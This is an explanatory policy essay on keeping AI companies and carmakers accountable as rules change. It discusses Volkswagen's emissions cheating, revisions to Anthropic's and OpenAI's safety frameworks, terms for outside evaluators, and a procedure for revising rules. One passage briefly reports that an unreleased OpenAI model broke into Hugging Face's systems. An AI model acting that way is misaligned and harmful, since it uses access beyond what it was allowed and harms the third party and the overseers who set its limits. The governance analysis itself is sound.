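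Compute and capability scores work better together. The Commission could raise the automatic threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and require models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ to take the full set of capability tests. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then avoid the strictest duties only if it scored below the reference model. Under the efficiency assumption used above, such a model could match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier, so a higher compute threshold alone would miss it. The tests cost far less than a thorough evaluation. As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Efficient models below 10²⁵ would still escape both checks, so the Commission would have to use its power to designate them individually.

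## Keeping companies accountable while the rules change

Changing a rule can allow companies to pass when they were about to fail. Suppose ten health chatbots may give dangerously wrong answers at most 5% of the time, and three of them score 6%, 7% and 9%. If the regulator raises the limit to 10%, all ten pass, though none has become safer. The new limit may be justified, perhaps because doctors do no better on the same questions. But the rule has lost some of its accountability value, which is its ability to show that a company failed a standard set in advance.

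### What a revision can damage

Accountability value has four parts, and a careless revision can damage any of them.

| Part | How a revision could damage it |
|---|---|
| A standard fixed before the conduct | The regulator sees the scores, then raises the limit to 10% |
| Results comparable over time | The regulator switches to easier questions, so a fall from 7% to 4% may mean nothing |
| Public reasons for the change | The new limit appears without explanation, so nobody can tell a correction from a favour |
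| A decision-maker other than the party judged | The company that scored 7% chooses the new limit |

When a regulator announces a new test a year ahead and fully explains the reasons, the only loss is that new results can't be compared with old ones. Losing an independent decision-maker is more serious, because a company that controls the rule can also choose when to change it, what to compare and how much to explain.

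A rule can make it easy to hold companies accountable and still be a bad rule. American limits on supercomputer exports were precise and public, and anyone could show that an exporter had broken them, but by the late 1990s they no longer served their purpose. A regulator therefore often has to give up some accountability to get a better rule, as the European Union did with diesel cars.

### Volkswagen and the European road test

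Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software used signs like these to turn the emissions controls fully on during the test and down on the road.

In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied. For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve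 its next models without an explanation, it admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The regulators had a strong case because both the limit and the ban on such software were older than the cars.

The EU had been preparing a road test since 2011. National governments agreed on its strictness in October 2015, a month after Volkswagen's admission, and the European Commission adopted it the next year in Regulation 2016/646. The legal limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. For the road test, the regulation multiplied this limit by a "conformity factor", which later regulations reduced.

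| New models from | Conformity factor | Allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 (1.5 in the original plan) | 114 (120) |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The original factor of 2.1 included two allowances. An extra 0.5, or 40 mg/km, was added because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory. Another 0.6, or 48 mg/km, gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Some margin for error is fair, since a car that truly emits 80 mg/km would otherwise fail about half its tests by chance. But a manufacturer that knows the margin can design a car to use it up.

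Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which wanted cleaner air, challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them, holding that the Commission had no power to alter a limit set by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It left the factors in force for a time so that lawmakers could respond. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, which could still restrict traffic. It dismissed their case without deciding whether the Commission had the power to set the factors.

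The new test was still an improvement, because a weak limit with a good test was better for reducing pollution than a strict limit that cars met only in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that modern diesel cars emitted about 560 mg/km on the road, roughly seven times the EU limit. Such a car could pass in the laboratory but would fail a road test with a limit of 168 mg/km.

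The new rule made manufacturers less accountable. EU law already required them to design cars that met the limit in normal use. A car that emitted 150 mg/km on the road failed that standard but passed under the new rule. Officials could have kept the allowance and still recorded such a car as "over the limit, within the temporary margin". Buyers and city governments would then have known which manufacturers had met the original standard and which had needed the allowance.

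### Who can change the rules for AI

In the diesel case, the manufacturers could lobby over the limit but could not rewrite it. Some of the most detailed rules for advanced AI are company policies, which the companies can rewrite.

| Rule | Who changes it | Who outside the company can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Nobody |
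| Compute threshold in the EU's AI Act | European Commission | European Parliament or the Council |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts draft it; EU bodies assess it | The EU bodies |
| White House accord | The administration and the companies that signed | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It must consult experts from the member states, and the act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council (which represents national governments) objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. This procedure protects independence but slows changes somewhat. Bertuzzi describes the pending decision on the threshold as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability.

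Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, write their own safety frameworks, including the levels of risk they will accept. For each update, they must record what changed and why, and the EU's AI Office can question the result. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way of meeting its duties under the AI Act.

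Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its voluntary commitments include independent assessments of safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have the standards they are supposed to apply.

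### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By July 2026 it had published nine versions, five of them that year. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in its February 2026 rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

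Anthropic's promises to delay a model now depend on competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
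| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| None of these | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

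The last row covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, it lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its influence on safety research. This is a serious argument about risk, but it makes a breach of the commitment in the first row hard to prove. An outsider would need to know what evidence Anthropic had about its competitors' unreleased models.

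Anthropic also changed the definition of "highly capable" twice in 2026. The main difficulty was recognising a dramatic acceleration. The policy's example starts from models whose effective scale, a combination of computing power and better methods, grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, making it 81-fold. Now suppose other sources of progress weaken, and growth would fall to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without those tools, since 3 × 3 = 9. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this case would not count as an acceleration, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect a faster one.

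That reading is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway progress. But the same definition determines when the promises to delay apply and when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic therefore settled an open question about a rule that binds it, and its answer postpones both obligations.

Another change in July weakened an internal check on Anthropic by narrowing the group of employees who must receive its unredacted risk reports. The company previously had to share them with all staff who hold ordinary clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees and give the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. The same revision strengthened another check by requiring the company to disclose publicly that it has made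 redactions.

### The case for flexibility, and the replies

Anthropic's experience with its early rules supports some flexibility. Its 2023 policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and Anthropic says this made teams favor frequent tests over more thorough ones. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each change.

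Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more generally that AI companies may not have the decades that mature industries took to develop their risk management. He therefore recommends that they publish rough commitments early and improve them with use, much as they do with products. He suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and argued for the 2026 rewrite.

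The number of revisions would itself be a poor metric, because a company could score well by revising often and weakening its rules each time. The list of open questions is more useful, since outsiders can see which ones remain unanswered.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped develop the original idea, says one goal was to create "forcing functions", commitments that make a company act urgently. Its example is a policy under which a company cannot safely train a certain model until it has certain protections. Such a commitment works only if the company expects to keep it, because staff have less reason to hurry if they believe management will move the deadline. Anthropic now tries to create the same pressure with a public list of safety goals, and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it.

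GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and that other companies may use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi concludes that it rests on trust.

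These replies are compatible. Openly withdrawing a promise does less damage than secretly breaking it, but it still shows that the next promise may not last. The practical remedy is to keep a dated record of the company's promises, and Anthropic's has been uneven.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise had included for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the newer one defined the capability thresholds. The main version history did not clearly flag the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. The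 change log in version 3.4 records the decision to drop it under March 2025.

A better example is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former safety goals with their original wording, target dates and results. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The company judged its own success, but readers can at least compare the result with the goal as first written.

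### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but The Decoder reports that management makes the final decisions.

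In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

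The public acknowledgement is valuable because OpenAI would break its own framework if it relaxed a requirement secretly. The condition on overall risk is weaker. If OpenAI judges each adjustment separately, ten adjustments that each raise the risk by 3% could all seem too small to matter, yet together they would raise it by 34%. A better clause would compare the total risk with its level before the first adjustment.

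The requirement that risks be "sufficiently" small is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, argues that nobody can tell how much assurance would meet it. If a company decides for itself what counts as sufficient, it can relax the requirement without changing the wording, and a change log would not show it.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds. An unreleased model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing deserves suspicion because OpenAI already knew which thresholds were about to constrain it. But OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run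 on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company looking only for an easier rule would avoid such delays and overhead. The clearest evidence of OpenAI's intent will be whether models that reached a threshold in the old text still face equally strong requirements in the new one.

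OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI updates it as its processes and the requirements change. California requires a large developer that materially changes its legal framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This rule doesn't cover promises that appear only in a company's voluntary policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees Anthropic's two documents as evidence that a company can prepare one submission for the law and another that reflects what it really does. He also doubts that any required risk report would be hard to game.

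In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. The company does not defend self-regulation as a permanent arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. His proposal is some evidence that Anthropic would accept outside judgment, though he leaves the details to future legislation.

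### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

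| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information much as they would with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Not available | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
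| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to use what staff tell it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion |
| Right to object | METR can say whether redactions were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

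Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators. METR has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers who see that "outside experts" reviewed a model should therefore ask which level of access they had.

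*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The researchers' access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal messages. This is a real limitation, because employees can point out what an evaluator didn't know to ask about. OpenAI replies that no standards exist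 yet for such work, that it expects to give deeper access, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

The companies gave up some control only recently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but the information they want to protect can also matter for judging a risk. If a report concludes that a safeguard is weak and the company redacts the test results behind it, readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

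Evaluators also depend on what a company chooses to show them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. METR saw some of that evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic's policy for formal reviews of its risk reports bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company's mission. These rules help, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back may still soften its findings. Even a candid evaluator can only report what it finds, and can't stop a release or block a change to the rules.

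### A procedure for revising a rule

A regulator can design every revision to keep companies accountable. Suppose the regulator wants to replace the health chatbot test because it leaves out questions about combining medicines.

| Element | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|
| Purpose clause | "This limit exists to prevent patients from coming to harm by following a chatbot's advice" |
| Review date | Each January, outside doctors examine 20 approved chatbots |
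| Notice | The regulator publishes its proposal in March, takes comments until May and starts the new test in September |
| Change log | The old and new wording, the date, the reason and who asked for the change |
| Old and new metrics side by side | Every chatbot takes both tests for a year |
| No pardon | A chatbot that failed the old test before September keeps that failure on its record |
| Emergency route | An immediate change lapses after 90 days unless the regulator confirms it after public comment |

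The purpose clause comes first because the other steps are measured against it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a 2019 US nuclear energy law whose stated purposes include allowing innovation in advanced reactors. If a clause directs courts to interpret the rule by its purpose, even judges who normally keep to the literal text must do so, and such clauses have influenced important court decisions. A vague purpose such as "promote trustworthy AI" would help little, since almost any revision could be said to serve it.

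Regular reviews often become box-ticking in the United States, but the same article reports that many experts still recommend them and that they often work well in other countries, so their design probably matters. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, because the outside review it provides for about once a year covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures made anyone safer.

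A review is harder to reduce to a formality if a bad result has a fixed consequence. In the chatbot example, the regulator could promise to reopen the rule if outside doctors judge four or more of the 20 chatbots unsafe. A random sample will trigger this about 89% of the time if 30% of approved chatbots are unsafe, but less than 2% of the time if only 5% are. The doctors should do the judging, not the officials who wrote the test. The law could also make the rule expire if nobody does the review, but that would give companies a reason to delay it. A safer penalty is to make the head of the agency explain publicly why the review wasn't done.

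Running both tests for a year preserves comparability. Suppose the limit is 5% on each.

| Chatbot | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 4% |
| B | 4% | 9% |
| C | 7% | 4% |

Chatbot B had been passing because the old test left out B's weak subject, which is the kind of problem the revision was meant to find. Chatbot C fails the old test and passes the new one. If the regulator published only the new results, C would look as good as A. If it publishes both, anyone can ask which questions C got wrong and whether the new test dropped them for a good reason. Running both tests roughly doubles the cost of testing. If the old questions have leaked, the overlap is less useful, and a few months of it may be enough.

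Advance notice of a rule change gives companies time to adapt, but also time to prepare for the test, so the March proposal should not include the test questions.

The rule against pardons needs explicit legal wording. A US statute of 1871 preserves penalties when Congress repeals the law that created them, unless the repeal expressly cancels them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, gives criminal offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. A regulator who changes a limit should therefore state that the earlier limit still applies to earlier conduct, as far as the law allows. If the old test was faulty, the regulator can cancel the fine but still publish the original result with a note about the fault. The regulator should not punish a company under the new test for what it did before September.

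US agencies need a faster way to change rules in an emergency. Normally they have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. They can skip some of these steps for "good cause", or issue an interim final rule that applies immediately and complete the procedure later, as the Commerce Department did with its limits on AI chips in 2023. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* supports such flexibility but warns that many of these shortcuts are narrow or open to legal challenge.

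The emergency route should make it easier to tighten a rule than to relax it. If a chatbot starts recommending a lethal combination of medicines, people may die if the regulator waits until September, while an unnecessary 90-day restriction loses a company money. Relaxing a rule can occasionally be urgent too, for instance when a faulty test keeps a useful medical system off the market. The regulator can then grant that system a temporary exemption, publish the failed result and the reason, and leave the limit in place for everyone else. In either case, somebody who did not make the emergency decision should do the later review.
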